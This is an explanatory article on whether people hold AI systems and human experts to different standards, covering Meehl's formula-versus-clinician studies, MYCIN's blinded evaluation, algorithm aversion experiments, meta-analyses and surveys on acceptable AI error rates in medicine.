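# Public reactions to AI and human experts doing the same work, and the debate over a double standard

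## What does it mean to judge AI and human experts by different standards?

Expert work, such as medical diagnosis, legal advice, grading or mathematical research, is work for which people normally rely on someone with long training. Statistical formulas have competed with professionals at some of this work since the 1920s, and artificial intelligence (AI) programs since the 1970s. Automated expertise is expert work done by a computer system. Doctors, psychologists and pollsters have studied how people respond to it. The response often depends on who people think did the work as well as on how good the work is.

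Suppose a clinic has a written report on a photograph of a mole, advising removal and giving reasons. The clinic shows the same report to 200 people, telling half that a dermatologist wrote it and half that an AI did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rates the report's trustworthiness at 5.6 on average and the second group at 5.1. These numbers are invented, but many real experiments work this way.

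Both groups read the same report, so the half-point gap must come from what readers believe about dermatologists and about AI. A double standard means asking more of one performer than of another on the same task when no relevant difference between them justifies it, and the gap alone does not show that. Most readers cannot tell from a photograph whether a mole is dangerous, so who wrote the report is part of their evidence. A reader who thinks that dermatologists get 95 of 100 such cases right, and AI systems 85, should trust the AI's report less. That reader applies the same standard to both reports, which is how likely each is to be right. If the 85 is out of date, the reader has made a factual mistake that better information would correct. A reader would be applying a double standard if they thought both were right 95 times in 100, saw no other difference that mattered, and still wanted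 more from the AI.

Differences other than accuracy might also justify judging AI and human experts by different standards. A patient can hold a doctor accountable in ways that do not easily apply to software, and an AI system used at many hospitals can repeat the same mistake at all of them. People disagree about how much these differences should matter.

### Error rates, single errors and extra demands

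The phrase "double standard" covers at least three complaints, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

One way to judge AI and human experts by different standards is to tolerate different error rates. A patient might accept a radiologist who misreads 5 scans in 100 but refuse an AI that misreads more than 2.

People can also apply a double standard in how they respond to errors. For example, a patient might go back to a radiologist who missed one tumour but never again use an AI that missed one. This can happen even if the patient would have accepted the same error rate from both beforehand.

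Someone who minds a machine's errors more than a human's will, if they reason consistently, also tolerate fewer of them. Suppose a correct answer gives the patient a benefit *b*, a wrong one does harm *c*, and the expert's error rate is *e*. Using the expert is worthwhile as long as (1 − *e*) × *b* is larger than *e* × *c*, which means *e* must be below *b*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the limit is 10%. If the same mistake feels like a harm of 19 when a machine makes it, the limit drops to 5%. But a person may set a low limit for machines without minding their errors more, because they expect machines to do better.

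The remaining complaint is about extra demands, such as an explanation or a human signature on the result. These can be strict even where the demand for accuracy is mild. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians what a computer program that advises doctors should be able to do. The physicians rated each item from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its advice ranked highest, at 1.42. "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" averaged −0.45, and never making an error in treatment planning averaged −0.25. On average, then, these doctors wanted a program that could explain its advice but did not insist that it be free of error, although their answers on both error items varied widely. The survey included no matching questions about human consultants, so we cannot tell whether they would have judged a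 colleague more leniently.

### Formulas against clinicians

The argument over whether professionals judge machines fairly is older than AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. In the clinical method, a professional weighs the facts in their head, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues. In the statistical or actuarial method, a fixed rule combines the facts.

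The rules were often crude. In a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors and counted how many were favourable for each person. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable fraction of cases undecided. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after interviewing them and looking at a thick file. An equation that used only high school record and an aptitude test predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

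Meehl found about 20 such comparisons. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later reported that the formula did as well or better in all of them. Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. By 1996 the pool had grown to 136 studies, on subjects from cancer recovery to business failure. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and the other 64 were roughly level.

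Meehl was not a neutral judge of his own thesis, but the design of the studies favored the clinicians. In most of them the clinicians had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. Robert Holt, Meehl's critic for decades, conceded the main point in 1986. The finding only concerns how to combine facts once someone has collected them. A formula may use a skilled clinician's rating as one of its inputs, so forecasting better than clinicians falls short of doing their whole job.

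Most professionals carried on without formulas. Grove and Meehl went through 17 objections and complained of a double standard in several. Some critics argued that a formula goes out of date as the world changes, but a clinician's experience also comes from the past. Others thought it unethical to use a formula that nobody had tested in their own clinic, while making daily decisions by personal judgment that nobody had tested there either. Both are extra demands in the sense above, since the critics demanded proof for the formula that they did not demand for their own judgment.

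A better objection is that the clinician may notice something the formula leaves out. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who sees that he has just broken his leg will know better. Grove and Meehl replied that clinician and formula are equally accurate when they agree, so any overall difference must come from the cases in which the clinician overrules the formula. If clinicians were usually right to overrule it, they would be more accurate overall, and they are not. Grove and Meehl accepted that although overruling does not improve accuracy on average, a few sound exceptions could be hidden among many poor ones. They knew of no study that had separated the sound exceptions from the poor ones.

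### MYCIN and its judges

MYCIN was an AI program that a Stanford University team built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It asked the doctor questions about the patient and applied if-then rules drawn from specialists.

The team tested it on blood infections twice. Five Stanford specialists reviewed its advice on 15 cases, and later ten specialists, half of them from other centres, reviewed another 15. Each time a majority approved about 75% of the recommendations. The judges knew they were assessing a computer. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, an account from the early 1980s, the team reported signs that judges in the first test applied "different (and perhaps more stringent) criteria" than they would to a human consultant. In the second, one judge objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

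The team therefore hid who had written each prescription. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, an edited version of a 1979 journal article, describes the test. The team collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from outside Stanford rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

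| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases approved by a majority of judges (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | average 55.5%, range 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 2 in total |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
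| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best faculty member by only 52 ratings to 50 on ten cases, which suggests it was about as good as the specialists. The judges were also unreliable. Any two of them agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. In 22 instances, a judge rated identical treatments for the same patient differently, with no way of knowing who had written either. The team suspected that differences in dose, which it had told the judges to ignore, explained some of these. The rest may be inconsistency, which a study of double standards has to rule out before it attributes differences in ratings to the author's identity.

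A majority of judges approved of 75% of MYCIN's advice when they knew who had written it and 70% when they did not. The disease, the patients and the judges also differed between the two tests, so the comparison cannot show whether hiding the author helped or hurt MYCIN. The blinded test did provide a figure for human experts. The team had wanted 90% approval before releasing MYCIN to hospitals, and no faculty member came near that. *The Problem of Evaluation* puts the best faculty rating at 70 to 80%, which is higher than any faculty member's figure in the published table. A later analysis, which scored the eight judges against each other, found an average of 70%. Because nobody had measured the specialists, MYCIN's makers had set it a standard that, on either figure, specialists could not meet.

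The record points to ordinary reasons why MYCIN never went into routine use, though people sometimes cite it as a case of prejudice against a machine. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the team explained that a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour, and that doctors would have had to retype laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. The team expected them to reject the program but never tested this. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the planned trial on hospital wards did not take place, and the team retired the program's medical knowledge base in 1978, before the blinded results appeared in print. The team's next system, ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer drugs, took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in by hand. Stanford's cancer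 clinic began limited use of it in 1981.

### How researchers measure reactions

The mole report is an example of a label experiment, in which everyone sees the same work and only the stated author differs. If chance decides who sees which label, the label must have caused any reliable gap in the ratings. (The blinded MYCIN test was the reverse. It hid the labels and let the work vary, and so measured quality.)

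Researchers usually report the gap as an effect size, *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers:

*d* = (average for AI − average for human) / standard deviation

With an average rating of 5.1 for the AI and 5.6 for the dermatologist, and a standard deviation of 1.25, *d* is −0.4. The negative sign means that people rated the AI lower. If the answers follow a bell curve, about a third of the people who saw the dermatologist's name gave a lower score than the average person who saw the AI's. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation lets researchers compare a study that used a 7-point scale with one that used 100 points. But *d* doesn't show why people rated the AI lower, since an honest belief that AI is less accurate and a plain dislike of machines can both produce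 −0.4. Experimenters can narrow down the reason by giving both groups the same accuracy figures, provided that people believe them.

In choice experiments, people pick between options that differ in several ways at once, such as a doctor who is right 90% of the time and an AI that is right 94% of the time and costs less. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate how much each feature affects people's decisions. If one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1 to an option's appeal and the word "AI" subtracts 0.5, the AI has to be five points more accurate to be equally appealing. This expresses the label's effect in points of accuracy, which a rating cannot do. The choices are usually hypothetical, though, and the estimate combines everything people associate with a doctor, from a reassuring manner to having someone to complain to.

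Researchers can also ask people for the highest error rate they would accept from a human and from an AI. The answers are the most direct evidence on tolerated error, but they depend on people having some idea of how often human experts are wrong. Even the MYCIN team, who worked with specialists every week, greatly overestimated how often specialists approve of one another.

Opinion polls can cover a whole population and track change by repeating the same question over the years. But they rarely show people any actual work, so each respondent judges whatever "AI" brings to mind that year. The results also depend on who answers. Of the 146 physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 41% of the doctors in the comparison sample replied.

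Observing what people do when the choice is real avoids the gap between what they say and what they do, but the same act can have many causes. A doctor may ignore a program because it is slow, because it is expensive or because nobody has mentioned it. Grove and Meehl suggested several reasons why clinicians avoided formulas, including fear of losing work, professional pride and a general dislike of being outdone by computers. They thought the biggest was probably poor scientific training, and noted that many practitioners had never heard that anyone had compared formulas with clinical judgment. These were conjectures, and the clinicians' behaviour alone could not show which was right.

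## When do people prefer a human expert to an AI?

Grove and Meehl could only guess why clinicians avoided formulas. Psychologists and marketing researchers have since run many experiments on when people accept a machine's judgment, mostly with members of the public, and for several years the results seemed to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" after finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. In 2019, one team reported that people follow advice from an algorithm more closely than advice from other people, while two others reported that people avoid algorithms for medical care and dating advice. The three teams had asked about different tasks and compared the machine with different humans.

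### Advice on numerical questions

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half read that the figure came from people in an earlier experiment, and half that an algorithm had calculated it. Both descriptions were true, because the figure was the average of 415 earlier guesses and taking an average is a simple algorithm. (The man weighed 164 pounds.)

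The team measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

*weight on advice* = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0% means the person ignored the advice, and 100% means they adopted it. People gave the advice an average weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people (*d* = 0.42). Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and moved by these average amounts would end at 152 pounds in the algorithm group and 149 in the other group.

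The gap also appeared on questions that seem less suited to a machine. When people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave 37% weight to advice from an algorithm and 21% to advice from other people. When they predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a possible date, the weights were 38% and 26%. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the dating experiment to 119 academic researchers and offered a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected participants to give human advice 14 points more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants had given it about 12 points less.

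In most of these experiments, though, the human advisers were other members of the public. Someone can prefer an algorithm to a stranger's guess and still prefer a dermatologist to an algorithm. The word "algorithm" also suggests that somebody has processed data, which is a fair reason to expect a better answer.

In another experiment, 403 people estimated where a US state ranked by number of airline passengers, and their bonus depended on accuracy. 88% staked their bonus on an algorithm's estimate when the alternative was another participant's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be confidence in oneself. The clinicians in Meehl's dispute also had to choose between a formula and their own judgment.

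Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 professionals in US national security, who made forecasts at work more often than the 301 lay people in the comparison group. Both groups repeated the weight task and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union by July 2017. The lay people again relied more on the algorithm's advice. The professionals relied little on advice from either source, which suggests they were resisting advice in general more than algorithms in particular. Lay people given an algorithm's advice made more accurate forecasts than the professionals did. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because it covers only three events and the advice gave one that did happen a 12% chance.

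Even people who favoured the algorithm gave its advice too little weight. In a follow-up with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues explained that the human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess and the algorithm's was the average of 314 people's guesses. One stranger's guess should get about as much weight as one's own, or 50%, and an average of 314 guesses should get nearly 100%. Participants gave the stranger 24% and the algorithm 34%, so they underweighted the algorithm by much more.

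### Medical care and the fear of being treated as average

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use a health service from an AI than the same service from a comparable human. They would also pay more to switch from an AI provider to a human one than to switch the other way.

Three of the experiments varied accuracy. Participants compared provider X, always a human, with provider Y, who was a human for some participants and a computer for others. The tasks were skin cancer screening, sorting possible emergencies and implanting a pacemaker. Y was either as good as X, slightly better or much better. Participants rated their preference on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for Y. Preference for Y rose when Y performed better, but it rose less when Y was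 a computer. Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resist medical AI even when it performs better.

In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) read the same data differently. In all six conditions where the computer was more accurate, the average answer was above 4, ranging from 4.64 to 5.97, so participants preferred the computer to the less accurate human. Accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether the provider was a human or a computer. Participants still liked a more accurate computer less than a human with the same advantage in accuracy. This gap resembles a double standard more closely than a refusal to use AI would, because the stated performance was the same.

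Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always refuse AI. They see the preference for a human as one consideration among several, which a large enough advantage in accuracy or price can outweigh. They cited their choice experiment, in which providers were human or robotic, cost $20 to $60 and were right 81%, 84% or 87% of the time. The type of provider influenced choices most, followed closely by accuracy and distantly by price. Such rankings depend on the options offered, though, and accuracy had limited influence partly because it varied by only six points. Preferences also varied widely. The average appeal score for a robotic provider was −30 with a standard deviation of 52, so if the scores followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants leaned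 towards the AI.

Longoni and colleagues traced the resistance to what they call uniqueness neglect, people's worry that an AI will overlook what is particular about their case. People who saw themselves as more unusual than others resisted AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as tailored to the individual, when the AI only supported a human doctor who made the decision, and when participants chose on behalf of someone else. The last result counts against a plain dislike of machines as the explanation, since that dislike ought to carry over to other patients.

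Uniqueness neglect is the patient's version of the objection that a formula will miss a broken leg. An accuracy rate of 90% describes patients in general, so a patient may reasonably ask whether it holds for them. A patient who thinks a doctor would notice something unusual about their case that an AI would miss has a consistent reason to prefer the doctor. That belief could still be wrong, as clinicians' record of overruling formulas suggests.

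### Objective and subjective tasks

The preference also depends on the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarizes six experiments comparing objective tasks, which rest on measurable facts, with subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. In one experiment, four Facebook ads offered either financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people who saw the human ad clicked on it, compared with 1.6% for the algorithm ad. For dating advice, the rates were 2.1% and 0.5%. Clicks are only weak evidence of trust, but they show how people behaved in daily life, not how they answered a survey.

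Dating and finance differ in many ways besides objectivity, so Castelo and colleagues also varied the description of a single task, predicting the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some participants read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 under the objective description and 0.22 under the subjective one. The gap disappeared when participants first read that algorithms can make art and music and recognize emotions.

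### The capability-personalization framework

The results so far suggest that people ask whether a machine is better than a human at the task and whether it will treat them as an individual. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a theory on these two questions and tested it with a meta-analysis, combining the results of 163 earlier studies. These studies, which included those by Logg, Longoni and Castelo, had 82,078 participants and yielded 442 effect sizes.

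Under their capability-personalization framework, people prefer AI for a decision only if they believe both that AI is more capable than humans at it and that it doesn't require personalization, meaning attention to the individual's own circumstances. Otherwise, they prefer a human. Making an AI more accurate should therefore win people over for impersonal tasks, but should not be enough on its own for personal ones.

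To test whether people's preferences depend on how capable AI seems and whether a task needs personalization, the team had raters judge both qualities for each of 93 decision contexts. The team then sorted the studies into four groups based on these ratings and averaged the effect sizes. When AI seemed more capable and personalization seemed unnecessary, the average was *d* = 0.27, favoring AI. In all other cases combined, it was −0.50, favoring humans.

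The table below shows the average for each of the four groups, from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*. These averages leave out eight extreme results. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the data estimate each average. The examples come from MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, except psychotherapy, which is an illustration.

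| | Personalization seems unnecessary | Personalization seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable than humans** | Forecasting a product's sales; estimating a painting's period. *d* = 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | Diagnosing skin cancer; recommending films. *d* = −0.43 (−0.54 to −0.32) |
| **AI does not seem more capable** | Running an experiment with human participants. *d* = −0.47 (−0.64 to −0.31) | Psychotherapy. *d* = −0.36 (−0.47 to −0.25) |

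The directions of the effects fit the framework. People were no more averse to AI when both conditions were unmet than when only one was, which suggests that either doubt is enough to make them prefer a human.

Skin cancer diagnosis and film recommendation are the interesting cases for the double standard debate, because people there seem to prefer a human even though AI is at least as good. That preference is an average from only 27 effect sizes, and it leaves open what people want from personalization. Some may think that an impersonal system will get their case wrong, while others may want a person to listen to them whatever the result. If patients see good evidence that the AI handles unusual cases well, only the first motive should fade.

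Qin and colleagues also checked a more familiar explanation, that people want machines for logic and humans for feelings. Thirteen coders rated how much each decision involved logical reasoning and how much it involved emotion. Neither rating helped predict when people would prefer AI. Where coders saw AI as more capable, *d* was 0.07 for unemotional decisions and 0.18 for emotional ones, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. These results count against dividing real tasks into logical ones for machines and emotional ones for people. They don't contradict Castelo's stock index experiment, which changed beliefs about a task without changing the task.

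Several other factors shifted the results. People were more favourable to physical robots than to software. They were also more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour, so surveys may overstate how readily people will use it. They were less favourable when the same people judged both the AI and the human than when separate groups judged each. Comparing the two directly seems to bring out the preference for a human, though Logg and colleagues found that 75% of participants who could choose between two advisers chose the algorithm over another participant.

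People were also more favourable to AI in countries with low unemployment, and more averse to it in countries with high levels of education and internet use. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, suggested that people who worry about being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. The data are consistent with that, but they compare whole countries, which differ in much besides unemployment, so they do not show that the people who feared for their jobs were the ones who disliked AI.

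### How large is an effect of −0.50?

By the rule of thumb in the last section, −0.50 is a medium effect. It is easier to picture when converted to the chance that a randomly chosen person who rated the AI gave a lower rating than a randomly chosen person who rated the human.

Suppose both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, *s*. With *d* = −0.50, the human's rating is higher by 0.50*s* on average. Both ratings vary, so the difference between them varies more than either does, with a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, or about 1.41*s*. The average difference is therefore 0.50/1.41 = 0.35 standard deviations above zero. In general:

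chance that the AI's rating is lower = Φ(−*d*/√2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its middle. Φ(0.35) is about 0.64, so the AI's rating is lower 64% of the time and higher 36% of the time. If the label made no difference, the split would be 50 to 50. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average consumer response to AI of *d* = −0.21 across 440 effect sizes, which means the AI's rating is lower about 56% of the time. In the favourable group, where *d* is 0.27, the AI's rating is higher about 58% of the time. These effects are real, but opinions overlap a great deal in every case.

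Results also vary widely around these averages from study to study. The supplement gives an 80% prediction interval for each group, the range in which the results of four out of five new studies should fall. For impersonal tasks at which AI seems more capable, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could easily find mild aversion where the framework predicts appreciation. For impersonal tasks at which AI does not seem more capable, it runs from −1.12 to 0.17. Knowing whether a task meets both conditions therefore gives only a rough idea of how people in a particular study will react.

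### Weak points in the evidence

The framework is about what people believe, but coders, not the participants, made the ratings. If the coders share the participants' opinions, part of the result is close to a truism, since people will prefer AI where they think it does better. If their opinions differ, some studies are in the wrong group. A single rating for each context also cannot capture disagreement among those involved. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who sees sorting résumés as an impersonal chore, while the applicants see their résumés as very personal.

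Researchers could better distinguish honest doubts from a double standard by asking each participant how accurate they thought the AI and the human were. They cannot make that distinction from an average over studies sorted by someone other than the participants.

The studies are also old, with articles dating from 2000 to 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in late November 2022. Much of the evidence is not about expert work, since the AI studied includes restaurant robots, automated news writers, self-driving cars and résumé filters. AI has improved greatly since then, and may now do well at some tasks that coders classed as ones it does badly. If the framework is right, this improvement should have led people to appreciate AI more for impersonal tasks, without changing how they react to it for personal ones.

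Selective publication may have distorted some of the averages. Published studies found more aversion to AI than unpublished ones did for personal tasks at which AI did not seem more capable, and less aversion for personal tasks at which it did. The supplement's other tests of publication bias gave mixed results. The exact averages are therefore less certain than the overall pattern, which held when the team dropped the lower-quality studies and when it moved the cutoffs between groups.

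### AI as a tool and as an agent

While Qin and colleagues classified tasks, Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, studied features of the AI that a designer could change. Their meta-analysis covers 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with more than 119,000 people. They define acceptance as a positive attitude or behaviour towards AI as a substitute for a human at some task.

Li and colleagues start from two ways of seeing AI. People who see it as a tool ask whether it is useful, easy to use and worth the cost, as they would of any other equipment. People who see it as an agent, something that makes decisions and acts by itself, respond to it partly as they would to a person, so they care about how human it seems and who is in control. Of the six other recent meta-analyses Li and colleagues compared, two treated AI as a tool, two treated it as an agent, and two, by Qin's team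 and Zehnle's, did not specify.

Li's meta-analysis found a small overall reluctance to accept AI, which varied significantly with how capable the AI is, what role it plays, how broad its expertise is and how human it seems. Both meta-analyses found that capability matters, but Li's also found that people respond to social features, which make little sense as a way of judging a tool.

The distinction between tools and agents matters for double standards because people expect different things of each. A calculator needs to give the right answer, but a financial adviser also needs to act in good faith. Li and colleagues cite Vanneste and Puranam (2024), who found that people who see AI as an agent mind betrayal by it more and hold it to higher standards of trust. An AI that acts more independently may therefore face stricter demands than a simpler program of equal accuracy. Whether that is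 a double standard depends on whether people demand the same of a human in that role.

### Newer experiments

In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), the economist Elia Antoniou models aversion to algorithms as having two possible sources. People may think an algorithm is worse at the task, or they may find it unpleasant to choose one at all. To separate the two, she designed a preregistered online experiment in which participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. Economics is an impersonal subject, so the result fits the framework, provided that people now think algorithms are good at it. The result for subjective questions is harder to fit with Castelo's finding that people distrust algorithms on matters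 of opinion.

US researchers published a larger study in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. According to NEJM Clinician, 3,000 US adults imagined that an AI system at a medical facility had diagnosed a rash. Each saw two versions of the visit and said which they would trust more. The versions differed in whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed compared with clinicians, whether respected organizations had vetted it, and the data used to train it.

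People preferred an AI that performed at least as well as specialists, and accuracy outweighed every other feature, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). A clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%. Ana Bracic, one of the researchers, told EndoAI (2026) that she was surprised performance mattered most. In Longoni's choice experiment, the type of provider had mattered slightly more than accuracy, but accuracy varied over a six-point range, and the alternative to the AI was a human working alone. Every visit offered in the 2026 study involved an AI, so the result shows which features make medical AI more acceptable, not how many people would rather have seen a doctor. The AI was also imaginary, as in much of the earlier research, so participants were reacting to a description and might react differently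 to a chatbot they already use.

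## How many mistakes will people accept from an AI compared with a human?

In the 2026 rash study, people preferred an AI that performed at least as well as specialists, but they chose among performance levels set by the researchers. Other researchers have asked people to name an acceptable level themselves, or have inferred it from the risks people accept. These answers are easy to misread, because a person can set a very low limit on a machine's mistakes for reasons that would apply equally to a human's.

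### A poll in a Copenhagen hospital

Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg hospital in Copenhagen brought in an AI program that reads knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, a common joint disease. The program sorted patients without immediate supervision, although a radiologist or a trained radiographer read every image later. It got its first patient wrong, and the team was surprised at how sceptical this made them. They had no figure for how often the program could acceptably be wrong.

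*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a poll of staff at a morning conference in February 2022. The team used a polling app to ask how often it was acceptable for radiologists and radiographers to make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and how often it was acceptable for AI models. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

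If people set their limits by weighing the benefit of a correct reading against the harm of a wrong one, the formula from the first section implies that a mistake is about 8 times as bad as a correct reading is good at the 11.3% limit for humans, and about 14 times as bad at the 6.8% limit for AI. People would have to consider misreading the same knee nearly twice as bad when a machine did it.

The program got 13% wrong when the hospital's researchers validated it, and human readers got 10 to 14% wrong in the same kind of test. The Copenhagen staff's limit for humans therefore roughly matched how humans perform. Their limit for AI ruled out the program, but it would have ruled out the human readers too. MYCIN's makers had made a similar demand when they asked for 90% approval, but that was because nobody had measured the specialists' performance.

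The poll was small and informal. It covered one department, which had trained its staff in AI, and respondents included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists. Everyone answered the question about humans first, so they may have used that answer as a starting point for the one about AI. The program had also just made a mistake, and some of the staff may have heard about it.

The team excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person raises the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4%, which shrinks the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3. One odd answer can change the averages this much because the sample is so small.

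Nobody asked the staff for their reasons, but Lenskjold and colleagues suggest fear of unfamiliar errors, worry about jobs, and the goodwill built up among human colleagues. They add that some extra strictness could be justified, because programs of this kind are usually "locked" and give the same answer to the same image on day 100 as on day one, while a new human reader improves with practice.

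### What patients give up for accuracy

Patients in another survey seemed to care much less about who read their scans. Macular disease damages the part of the retina responsible for detailed vision, and doctors use regular scans to decide whether patients need more treatment. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, asked readers of a British charity's newsletter how they would want those decisions made. They used conjoint analysis, a choice experiment in which people may rank the options instead of picking one.

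The 181 people who finished the task ranked 13 versions of the service. The versions differed in who read the scan first, how often the result was wrong, how soon it arrived, and who checked it, if anyone.

| Feature | Options | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%, 10% or 20% | 34.4% |
| Second check | None, by a human or by an AI | 33.6% |
| Speed | One, two or four days | 21.1% |
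| First reader | Human or AI | 10.9% |

In the appeal scores behind these percentages, cutting errors from 10% to 5% raised a version's average by 0.79, while replacing an AI reader with a human raised it by only 0.024. The switch to a human therefore had about the same average effect as cutting the error rate by 0.15 percentage points. The first reader still gets 10.9% of the importance because that figure averages the strength of each person's preference, whether for the human or the AI. Those opposing preferences nearly cancelled out in the average score.

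The study can show that these patients had no general preference for a human reader, but not whether they held AI and humans to the same standard on errors. It therefore cannot test the Copenhagen result. Its method assumes that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of appeal, whatever the other features are. If a patient would accept 10% errors from a human but only 5% from an AI, the same rise in errors would reduce appeal more when the reader is an AI, and the method cannot represent that difference.

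The sample was also unusual. Those who finished the survey were subscribers interested enough to try it. Of the 374 people who began, 193 did not finish, and many found the ranking difficult.

A larger experiment on breast screening found much more resistance. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, had 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 choose between pairs of imaginary screening programmes. In Australia, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The programmes gave AI roles ranging from advising both radiologists to replacing them, and its accuracy ranged from better than 75% of radiologists to better than all of them.

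People valued accuracy, but the ratios of the experiment's preference weights show how much of it they wanted in exchange for a human. Replacing one of the two radiologists with an AI reduced a programme's appeal as much as a 14-point drop in the percentage of radiologists the AI outperformed. Using AI alone reduced it as much as a 52-point drop. The experiment varied this percentage by only 25 points, so even an AI that outperformed every radiologist could not make up for the absence of people.

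Those figures are averages across people who disagreed. For about 40% of the sample, accuracy mattered most, and they had no clear objection to AI working alone. Another 42% strongly opposed it. The remaining 18% objected to every reduction in the radiologists' role and cared a great deal about who owned the AI and whose data had trained it. An error rate low enough to satisfy the accuracy group might do little to persuade the others. Age may also matter. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey at a breast clinic, patients over 50 were more likely than those under 40 to prefer a radiologist even if the AI were more accurate.

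### As good as the average expert, or the best?

*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees in 2024 about how good an AI should be, with answers given in words instead of percentages. For an AI that helps dermatologists with diagnosis, 30% wanted it to match the best dermatologist and another 22% wanted it to be better than the best. Just over half therefore wanted a standard that most dermatologists would not meet.

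The survey did not ask what respondents would demand of a colleague who gave a second opinion, so it does not establish a double standard. There is also a practical reason for the high bar. A dermatologist who is right 90% of the time would do worse than she would alone if she always deferred to a program that is right 85% of the time. A program has to be about as good as the doctor using it before she should defer to it, so more accurate doctors need more accurate programs.

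The answers about melanoma screening by non-specialist health workers fit this reasoning. Only 38% of respondents wanted an AI for that use to match or beat the best dermatologist. Those workers are less skilled than specialists, so a weaker program could still help them.

In an earlier survey, answered in 2019, 63% of Australian dermatologists wanted diagnostic aids to be at least as good as the best dermatologists. The drop to 52% in the later survey could mean that attitudes have softened, but only 16% of those invited to that survey replied.

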